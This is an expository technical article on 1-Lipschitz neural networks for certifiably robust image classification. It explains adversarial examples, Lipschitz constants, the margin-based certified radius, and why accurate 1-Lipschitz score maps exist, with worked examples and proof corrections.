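# 1-Lipschitz neural networks for certifiably robust classification, and why training falls short of the theory

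## What is a stable classifier, and what is a Lipschitz constant?

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is one whose outputs for any two inputs are never further apart than the inputs. Researchers build such networks mainly to classify images, because this limit lets them prove, for each image, that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Ordinary networks come with no such proof, and someone can often change their labels by altering an image too slightly to see. 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for lower accuracy, and much of the research on them is about whether this comes from the constraint itself or from how people train them.

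### Scores and labels

A classifier takes an input, for instance the pixel values of an image written as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and returns one of $C$ labels. A neural network does this in two stages. The score map $F$ turns the input into $C$ numbers, one per class. It is a chain of layers, and a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, most often the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Then comes the rule "take the class with the largest score":

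$$f(x) = \arg\max_k F_k(x).$$

The resulting function $f$ is the label map. When classes tie, Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, choose the one listed first. With only two classes, the sign of a single score, $F_1 - F_2$, gives the label.

The label map is discontinuous even though the score map is continuous. The rule that converts scores to labels also discards the overall scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no labels.

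### Small changes that flip the label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. For every image they tried, on several networks, it found a change that was hard or impossible to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, since the classifier still labelled 51% of the digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

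To say how large a change $\delta$ is, one needs a norm. Two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. It is the usual choice for 1-Lipschitz networks, and $\|\cdot\|$ without a subscript denotes it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each changes by 8/255, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change is about 0.03 and the $\ell_2$ norm is about 1.74. Radii in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable.

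The same arithmetic helps to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ pixel values. An attacker who can change each value by $\varepsilon$ raises it where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. This increases the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to be the main cause. They changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph using $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

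The problem persists more than a decade later. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network correctly labels 94.78% of test images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy is 0% under attacks of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255.

### Robust, and provably robust

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of places where the label changes. The distance from an input to it,

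$$\inf\{\|x - z\| : f(z) \neq f(x)\},$$

is the exact amount of disturbance that the label at $x$ can withstand. (Liu and Hansen integrate this distance over the whole input domain and call the result class stability.) A label map is $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has the same label as $x$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being robust at an input is different from being provably robust there. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool, yet offer no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, so robustness is easy to prove, but the distances may be tiny. A certified radius is a distance within which the label provably cannot change, and is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. It concerns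 only stability, so if the network is wrong at $x$, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label everywhere within the radius.

A network's certified robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least $\varepsilon$. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy on the test set. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. The 0% accuracy under attack that Salvatore and colleagues report is therefore conclusive, but a high score would not have been.

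Formal verification and randomised smoothing can also provide certificates. Formal verification encodes the network and the permitted changes to the input as constraints for a solver, but solving them exactly is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, so it requires many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one evaluation, because the certificate can be computed from that constant and the output scores.

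The relevant quantity there is the margin, the lead of the winning class $y = f(x)$ over the runner-up:

$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x).$$

During training, $y$ is instead the true class, so the margin is negative when the network is wrong. A large margin alone does not prove stability, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the decision boundary. A proof also needs a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

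### The Lipschitz constant

A map $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$, the largest factor by which $F$ can stretch the distance between two points. The function $3t$ has constant 3, and $\sin t$ has constant 1. The function $t^2$ on the whole real line has none, because its slope grows without limit. The ReLU has constant 1 because its slope is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the kink.

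For a linear layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$, the bias cancels in the difference, which leaves $\|W(x - x')\|$. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and it reaches this maximum for vectors along the corresponding singular direction. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore its largest singular value, written $\|W\|_2$. This is easy to compute with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$ and rescales it to length 1, so that the vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. When $W$ is orthogonal, meaning $W^\top W = I$, we have $\|Wv\|^2 = v^\top W^\top W v = \|v\|^2$ for every $v$, so the layer preserves all lengths and has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, collect proofs of these facts, along with constants for the common nonlinear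 functions.

Constants multiply along a chain. If $F$ has constant $L_F$ and $G$ has constant $L_G$, then

$$\|G(F(x)) - G(F(x'))\| \le L_G\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L_G L_F \|x - x'\|.$$

A network with ReLUs and weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$ satisfies the product bound $L \le \|W_1\|_2 \cdots \|W_K\|_2$, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Their values for AlexNet's eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is roughly 790,000. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

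The product bound is easy to compute but usually far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 3, so the product bound is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. The bound is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in trained networks these directions tend not to line up. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised case where every layer has one dominant direction, oriented at random. The bound is then too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each nonlinear layer between two linear ones, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. They also trained a ten-layer network on inputs with only two coordinates, where a fine grid of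 points gives a good estimate of the true constant. That estimate was about 17, while the product bound was 19,248.

Computing the constant exactly is hard. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are switched on, and its constant is the largest stretch in any region. The number of on/off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers of weights with ReLUs in between, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to every $\ell_p$ norm. With three layers or more, even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard. They also show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, checking the regions one by one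 is essentially the best general method, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, which makes it infeasible for 3,072 coordinates.

These are worst-case results, and there are better upper bounds than the plain product. Scaman and Virmaux reduced their bound for AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million, which is still too large for a useful certificate. The practical alternative is to limit the constant before training begins. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth.

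### Why the constant belongs to the scores

The phrase "1-Lipschitz classifier" is slightly misleading, because the label map of a useful classifier is never Lipschitz on a connected domain (one that is all in one piece, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1). If the classes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the labels of two inputs on either side of a decision boundary differ by at least 1, however close the inputs are. No finite $L$ can therefore bound the change in label by $L$ times the distance between the inputs. A Lipschitz label map on such a domain would have to give every input the same label.

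A gap between the classes makes the label map's Lipschitz constant finite. In an example from Liu and Hansen, inputs from $-1$ to $-\varepsilon$ have label 0 and inputs from $\varepsilon$ to 1 have label 1. The constant is $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as the gap closes. Changing the second label from 1 to 1000 makes the constant a thousand times larger, though the classification problem is the same. A measure of stability should not depend on class numbers, because they are only names.

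The constant in "1-Lipschitz classifier" is therefore always the score map's constant, and it does not by itself determine how the label map behaves. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores of any ordinary network with constant $L$ by $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz. Its labels, accuracy and true robustness stay the same. Its margins shrink by the factor $L$, which is why certified radii depend on the margin relative to the constant.

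### How training works

Training means choosing the weights, collectively $\theta$, so that a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, averaged over the training examples, becomes small. Gradient descent does this in many small steps against the slope,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size; Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, write the rule out weight by weight. The obvious loss would be the number of wrong labels. But a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a label, so the slope of that count is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction to move in. People minimise a surrogate loss instead, a function of the scores with a usable slope. Three are standard, given here for one input $x$ with true class $y$.

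Squared error compares the scores with a one-hot target $e_y$, a vector with 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\|F(x) - e_y\|^2.$$

Cross-entropy first turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one may read as probabilities, and then takes the negative logarithm of the true class's share:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\tau F_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\tau F_k(x)}}.$$

The factor $\tau > 0$ is the temperature. Most software implicitly sets it to 1, and some papers divide by it instead of multiplying.

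Hinge loss is zero once the true class leads by a chosen amount $m$, and grows in proportion to any shortfall:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x))\bigr).$$

If a classifier gives three classes scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is the true class, the squared error is 0.35, the cross-entropy at $\tau = 1$ is about 0.91, and the hinge loss with $m = 1$ is 0.8. The predicted label is already correct, but gradient descent would keep changing the weights under all three losses.

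## Why does a Lipschitz constant of 1 protect a prediction?

A prediction changes when another class's score exceeds that of the predicted class. If the score map is 1-Lipschitz, the scores cannot move further than the input does, so the input must change a lot before a class with a much lower score can become the prediction. Specifically, the label at $x$ stays the same under every change shorter than the margin divided by $\sqrt2$.

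### The proof

Let $y = f(x)$ be the predicted class, let $\delta$ be a change to the input, and write $a_k = F_k(x+\delta) - F_k(x)$ for the resulting change in the score of class $k$. Because $F$ is 1-Lipschitz,

$$\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_C^2} \le \|\delta\|.$$

After the change, the lead of $y$ over another class $j$ is

$$F_y(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) = \bigl(F_y(x) - F_j(x)\bigr) + (a_y - a_j).$$

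The first bracket is at least the margin $M(x)$. For the second, note that $(a_y - a_j)^2 \le 2(a_y^2 + a_j^2)$, since the right side minus the left is $(a_y + a_j)^2$, which is never negative. Taking square roots gives

$$|a_y - a_j| \le \sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_y^2 + a_j^2} \le \sqrt2\,\|\delta\|.$$

The new lead is therefore at least $M(x) - \sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$, which is positive as long as $\|\delta\| < M(x)/\sqrt2$. This holds for every $j$, so $y$ still wins. For a score map with constant $L$, the same steps give the radius

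$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives three classes the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The margin between the top two scores is 0.7, so the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt2$, or about 0.49. The smallest change that ties these scores lowers the first by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35. That change has length $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.49$, and because the network is 1-Lipschitz, the input has to move at least as far. The third score is 1.8 below the first, so a tie between them would require the input to move at least 1.27. On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly certify at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for which a margin of 0.2 is enough.

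The division takes almost no computation once the network has produced its scores. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds, whereas randomised smoothing took them about ten hours.

The true label appears nowhere in the proof, so a wrong prediction with a margin of 0.7 gets the same radius of 0.49.

### Where the √2 comes from

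The factor depends on whether the whole vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz or only each score separately. In the first case, which we assumed above, a large change in one score leaves less room for changes in the others. If instead each score comes from its own 1-Lipschitz network, the top score can fall by $\|\delta\|$ while the runner-up rises by $\|\delta\|$. The margin can then shrink by up to $2\|\delta\|$, so the radius is only $M(x)/2$, or 0.35 in the example. Li, Haque and colleagues had to use this weaker rule in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) for some earlier networks that they compared with their own.

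With two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score $s$, whose sign gives the label, the factor disappears. Any point $z$ on the decision boundary has $s(z) = 0$, so

$$|s(x)| = |s(x) - s(z)| \le \|x - z\|,$$

and the radius is at least $|s(x)|$. This agrees with the general formula. If a pair of scores $(F_1, F_2)$ is jointly 1-Lipschitz, the difference $F_1 - F_2$ has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$, and dividing it by $\sqrt2$ gives a single 1-Lipschitz score.

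Other norms need other factors. Li and colleagues prove that if $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz with the $\ell_p$ norm measuring both inputs and scores, the label cannot change within an $\ell_p$ distance of

$$\frac{M(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The factor $2^{1/q}$ is 1 for $p = 1$, $\sqrt2$ for $p = 2$ and 2 for $p = \infty$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every score can move by the full amount at once, so the margin can shrink by twice that amount. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of all the movements, so the margin shrinks by at most that sum. The proof is the one above with $|a - b|^p \le 2^{p-1}(|a|^p + |b|^p)$ in place of the inequality for squares.

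An $\ell_2$ certificate also gives some protection in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but not much. Changing each of $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ produces a change of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.49 covers changes of up to about 0.009 per value, slightly more than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

One can often improve on $\sqrt2$ by treating each pair of classes separately. What matters for the label is how fast the difference $F_y - F_j$ can change, and its constant may be well below $\sqrt2\,L$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculate it from the last layer. If $w_k$ is the row of weights that produces the score of class $k$, and the layers before it have constant $L'$, then the label is safe within

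$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{L'\,\|w_y - w_j\|}.$$

If two classes have rows of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, then $\|w_y - w_j\| = 1$, while the largest singular value of the two rows together is $\sqrt{1.5}$. The general formula therefore divides the margin by $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt{1.5}\,L' \approx 1.73\,L'$, and the pairwise formula divides it by $L'$. Under the pairwise formula, the class that gives the smallest radius may not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score may have a row that differs more from the winner's.

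### The margin means nothing without the constant

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not evidence of robustness by itself, because rescaling the scores multiplies the margin and the constant by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. A network with constant 10 and scores 21, 14 and 3 has the same certified radius of 0.49 as the one in the example.

An ordinary network lacks a usable value of $L$. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.42 with the estimated constant of 17, but only 0.0004 with the product bound. Only the smaller radius is a valid certificate, since the true constant could be larger than the estimate. A network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction has a known constant. Because that constant is fixed, training can't enlarge the margins by scaling up the scores and has to enlarge them relative to the constant.

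Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. A standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, gives the image a margin of 10.2, but they reach the decision boundary by moving the image only about 0.07 in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. A 1-Lipschitz network gives the same image a margin of 0.34, which is thirty times smaller, but that margin certifies the label within a radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance that reached the ResNet's boundary.

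The comparison is fair to the ResNet, because its distance to the boundary is at most 0.07, while the other network's is at least 0.24. The ResNet's margin falls by 10.2 over that distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146. Since this rate cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,L$, the ResNet's Lipschitz constant $L$ is at least 103. Dividing its scores by $L$ would leave a margin of at most 0.1. This is a single image, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the 1-Lipschitz network is right.

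### One constant for the whole input space?

The first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs did not use a global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, considered the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$. Along it, the lead of $y$ over $j$ changes by the integral of the slope of $F_y - F_j$. To close the lead, the path must be at least as long as the lead divided by the steepest slope on the way. They therefore bounded the slope within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, which gives the certified radius

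$$\max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{\, R,\;\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\max_{\|z - x\| \le R} \|\nabla F_y(z) - \nabla F_j(z)\|} \right\}.$$

The guarantee is capped at $R$ because the bound on the slope holds only inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may include points where the slope is steeper, so one chooses the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

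Hein and Andriushchenko objected to global Lipschitz constants. They argued that an ideal robust classifier's output barely changes within large regions and changes sharply between them, and that a global constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. But they could compute their bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation quickly gets harder with depth.

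Tsuzuku and colleagues went back to the global constant a year later. They proved the $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$ certificate and applied it to much larger networks, along with a training method that rewards large margins relative to $L$. They also measured where the certificate loses ground, using the chain

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{computed bound}} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{global constant}} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{local constant}} \le \text{smallest change that flips the label},$$

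where each constant stands for a bound on how fast the margin can change. The table shows their estimates of how much larger each quantity is than the one before it, for a small image classifier.

| Step in the chain | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From the computed bound to the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From the global constant to the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
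| From the local constant to the smallest flip found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Nearly all of the loss in the ordinary network comes from the computed bound, and very little from using one constant for the whole space. These numbers are rough, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated both true constants from the steepest slopes they could find, and used an attack to estimate the smallest change that flips a prediction. Margin training still raised the median certified radius from 0.012 in the ordinary network to 1.02. The attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the ordinary network, so that network was far more stable than its certificates guaranteed.

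Leino and colleagues then answered the objection in theory, for any finite set of inputs. If a two-class score certifies each of these inputs at radius $\varepsilon$ using local constants, then there is a score that gives them the same labels and certifies them all at the same radius using its global constant.

The label is the same throughout a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each input. Balls with different labels cannot overlap, so inputs with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The construction divides the space into cells, one for each input, so that every point belongs to the input nearest to it. It keeps only the walls between cells with different labels. The new score is the distance to the nearest such wall, positive on one side and negative on the other, and it is 1-Lipschitz. A point on a wall is equally far from the two inputs whose cells meet there. These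 inputs are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the point is more than $\varepsilon$ from both, and no other input is closer. Every input therefore has a score larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, which certifies it at radius $\varepsilon$.

So Hein and Andriushchenko's description of plateaus and sharp transitions fits the labels, but the scores can instead rise steadily from the boundary. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such scores, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. The new labels may also differ from the old ones away from the given inputs.

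In practice, this training only partly closed the gap between the computed Lipschitz bound and the network's measured slopes. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a computed bound of 15.8, while the steepest slope found anywhere was 11.0. The average found near individual images was 3.7, so a local constant could still have given noticeably larger certified radii. For the ordinarily trained network, the computed bound was about ten million and the average slope found near images was 96.

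### When the certificate is exact

A certified radius can be far smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, and the size of the gap varies between networks. Li and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10, including one by Qian and Wegman that has a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. At radius 36/255, its certified robust accuracy is 44.5% and its accuracy under attack is 72.1%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. For Li and colleagues' own network, the range is only 58.3% to 64.1%. Qian and Wegman's range is wider partly because their certificate divides the margin by 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, and partly because they designed their networks to resist attacks, not to produce certificates.

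Suppose there are two classes, and let $z$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $z$, the score goes from $s(x)$ to 0, changing at a rate of at most 1. The bound is therefore exact only if the rate is 1 along the whole line, which means that the gradient has length 1 and is parallel to the line. If the score changes more slowly on any part of the line, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

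Three scores on the real line show how certificates can differ even when the labels don't: $s(t) = t$, $s(t) = t/2$, and a score that equals $t$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ and is constant on either side of that interval. All three are 1-Lipschitz and assign the same labels, with the boundary at 0. At $t = 1$, the true distance to the boundary is 1, but the certificates are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so only the first score certifies the full distance.

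A signed distance function $s$ is the two-class form of the distance map. Béthune and colleagues note that the gradient of such a score also gives the best attack, because the point $x - s(x)\nabla s(x)$ lies exactly on the boundary. An attacker can compute this point in one step but must still change the input by the full certified distance.

With more than two classes, the factor $\sqrt2$ can itself make the certified radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary. The general formula is exact only if the winner's score falls and the runner-up's score rises at the same rate, $1/\sqrt2$ each per unit of distance. The distance map gives the correct class the distance $r$ to the boundary and every other class zero, so only the winner's score changes on the way to the boundary. The margin is $r$, but the general formula certifies only $r/\sqrt2$, or 71% of the true distance. The pairwise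 form of the certificate certifies the full distance $r$, because the difference between any two of the map's scores is itself 1-Lipschitz.

### Rounded corners

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, concludes that Lipschitz functions in general can reach this exactness, but the networks that people usually train cannot. Any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can have is also the boundary of a Lipschitz function whose certificates at radius $\varepsilon$ cover exactly the inputs that are truly $\varepsilon$-robust.

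Most of these networks are piecewise linear, as any network with ReLUs is, so their graphs are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The points with a given score form a surface with flat faces. But the points at a given distance from a corner form a rounded surface, so no piecewise linear score can match the distance everywhere around the corner.

Suppose one class occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are negative, and the score is $s(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. This score is 1-Lipschitz and changes sign at the boundary between the classes. At the point $(0.9, 0.9)$ it certifies a radius of 0.9, but the nearest point of the other class is at the origin, 1.27 away. The prediction is therefore robust at a radius of 1, but the score fails to certify it.

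The loss grows with the number of faces that meet at the corner. In $d$ dimensions, the certificate fails throughout a cube of side $\varepsilon$ next to the corner, but only the part of the cube within $\varepsilon$ of the corner really lacks robustness. That part makes up a share

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}\left(\frac12\right)^d$$

of the cube, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The share is 79% for $d = 2$, 52% for $d = 3$ and 0.25% for $d = 10$. The far end of the cube is $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so with ten faces the certificate can miss a point that is more than three times as stable as required.

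This thought experiment does not measure how often trained networks have such corners near real images. A larger network can also approximate the rounded surface with many small flat pieces. Leino argues that the network must then be larger than it needs to be to separate the classes, so that the certificate works, and he suggests smooth activation functions as a way to avoid the extra size.

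## Does an accurate classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 exist?

Yes, whenever every input has a true class, there is a 1-Lipschitz score map that predicts this class everywhere, except possibly on the decision boundary. The true class's score is the input's distance to the boundary, and every other class scores zero. Liu and Hansen prove that this map is 1-Lipschitz and that neural networks can approximate it arbitrarily closely. They also conclude that some accurate network must be stable in the Lipschitz sense, but this does not follow from their proof, because a network can be very close to a 1-Lipschitz map and still have steep slopes.

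### The distance map

Let $c(x)$ be the true class of an input $x$, and let $h(x)$ be its distance to the decision boundary, that is, to the nearest inputs of another class. The distance map $H$ has one score per class:

$$H_k(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } c(x) = k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Wherever $h(x) > 0$, only the true class has a positive score, so the prediction is correct. On the boundary, $h(x) = 0$ and all classes tie.

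Suppose the inputs are the real numbers, and class 1 changes to class 2 at the threshold 1. Then $h(x) = |x - 1|$ and

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} (1 - x,\; 0) & \text{if } x < 1, \\ (0,\; x - 1) & \text{if } x \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

The input 0.4 has scores $(0.6, 0)$ and the input 1.5 has scores $(0, 0.5)$. The inputs are 1.1 apart, but the scores are only $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.78$ apart. The only error is at $x = 1$, where both scores are zero and the rule "take the class listed first" wrongly gives class 1. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two classes, a better tie rule can remove this error. If one class contains all its own boundary points, as class 2 does here, ties should go to that class.

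A more obvious choice of scores would be $(1, 0)$ for class 1 and $(0, 1)$ for class 2, which Liu and Hansen use for comparison. A continuous map that takes these values everywhere except within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold must change by $\sqrt2$ across a gap of width $2\varepsilon$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt2/(2\varepsilon)$, or about 71 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Outside the gap, this map assigns the same labels as $H$. The distance map can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 because its scores are small near the boundary.

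The assumption that every input has a true class is doubtful for images, since most grids of pixel values don't depict anything. Liu and Hansen therefore give an extra label, $-1$, to every input outside the domain where the classes make sense. Under that definition, $h$ also depends on the distance to the edge of the domain. However, their worked examples ignore the edge, and this section does the same, so $h$ depends only on changes from one real class to another.

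### Why it is 1-Lipschitz

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ of the same class. Their scores differ in one place only, by $|h(x) - h(y)|$. For any input $z$ of another class,

$$h(x) \le \|x - z\| \le \|x - y\| + \|y - z\|.$$

Choosing $z$ so that $\|y - z\|$ is arbitrarily close to $h(y)$ gives $h(x) \le \|x - y\| + h(y)$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives $h(y) \le \|x - y\| + h(x)$, so $|h(x) - h(y)| \le \|x - y\|$.

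Now let $x$ and $y$ have different classes, and consider the straight line between them. Every point on it that is less than $h(x)$ from $x$ has the class of $x$, and every point less than $h(y)$ from $y$ has the class of $y$. If $h(x) + h(y)$ were larger than $\|x - y\|$, some point on the line would meet both conditions and would have two classes. So $h(x) + h(y) \le \|x - y\|$. Since $H(x)$ and $H(y)$ have their non-zero scores in different places,

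$$\|H(x) - H(y)\| = \sqrt{h(x)^2 + h(y)^2} \le h(x) + h(y) \le \|x - y\|.$$

Liu and Hansen prove this for every $\ell_p$ norm, with the same norm on inputs and scores. Their printed proof has a slip in the case where $x$ and $y$ have different classes. They mark two points on the segment between $x$ and $y$, the first class change starting from $x$ and the first starting from $y$. The last line of the proof pairs each endpoint with the wrong point, and the inequality fails if the segment passes through a third class. Swapping the two points fixes the proof, and von Berg and colleagues pair them correctly in their two-class version.

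Their version has a different flaw. They state the result for any path-connected domain, meaning one in which any two points are joined by a path inside it, but the proof needs the domain to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, a horseshoe-shaped domain could have two parallel arms 0.1 apart, one for each class, with the boundary at the bend. Two points facing each other across the gap are each 0.1 from the nearest input of the other class. With a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, their scores are 0.1 and $-0.1$. The scores differ by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 2. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, so it avoids this problem. Liu and Hansen's extra label also avoids it, because it gives every point of the space a label.

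### The margin equals the distance

The margin of $H$ at $x$ is $h(x) - 0 = h(x)$, the exact distance to the boundary. This margin certifies the full distance only if the difference between any two scores is 1-Lipschitz. The difference $H_i - H_j$ equals $h$ on class $i$, $-h$ on class $j$ and 0 on all other classes, so it is 1-Lipschitz by the inequalities above.

- Between two inputs of the same class, it changes by at most $|h(x) - h(y)| \le \|x - y\|$.
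- Between an input $x$ of class $i$ and an input $y$ of class $j$, it changes by $h(x) + h(y) \le \|x - y\|$.
- Between an input $x$ of class $i$ or $j$ and an input $y$ of a third class, it changes by $h(x)$. This is at most $\|x - y\|$, because $y$ is itself an input of another class.

The lead of the true class therefore shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance, so no perturbation smaller than $h(x)$ can change the predicted label. No larger certificate would be valid, because the true label changes at distance $h(x)$.

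The general formula divides the margin by $\sqrt2$, so it certifies only 0.35 instead of 0.5 for the input 1.5 in the threshold example. With two classes, a different choice of scores avoids this loss. If $s = H_1 - H_2$, the pair $(s/\sqrt2, -s/\sqrt2)$ is 1-Lipschitz and has margin $\sqrt2\,|s|$, so the general formula certifies the full distance $|s|$.

### Two classes

This difference $s$ is the signed distance function. *The Signed Distance Function* proposes that a classifier approximate $s$ instead of the usual function, which only indicates a point's class.

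Béthune and colleagues define it for two classes that may leave part of the space empty, placing the boundary at the points equally far from both classes. They also give a version for several classes, which is essentially $H$ with boundaries halfway between the classes.

They state that the signed distance function to the boundary of the Bayes classifier provides the largest certificates among all 1-Lipschitz classifiers of maximal accuracy. The Bayes classifier gives every input its most probable class. The restriction to maximal accuracy is necessary because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable. For a fixed boundary, the claim holds because the absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score never exceeds the distance to the boundary, and that of the signed distance function equals this distance at every input.

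If the data leave gaps, however, several boundaries can be equally accurate, and none is best for every input. Suppose the only inputs are $-1$ and $1$, with different labels. A boundary at 0 gives each a radius of 1, while a boundary at 0.5 gives them 1.5 and 0.5. Béthune and colleagues' formal statement concerns the worst case, which is the smallest change that flips any input's label. The halfway boundary is optimal by this measure. If the closest inputs with different labels are $g$ apart, any boundary that separates them crosses the segment between them, so one of them is at most $g/2$ from it. Every point of the halfway boundary is at least $g/2$ from all inputs.

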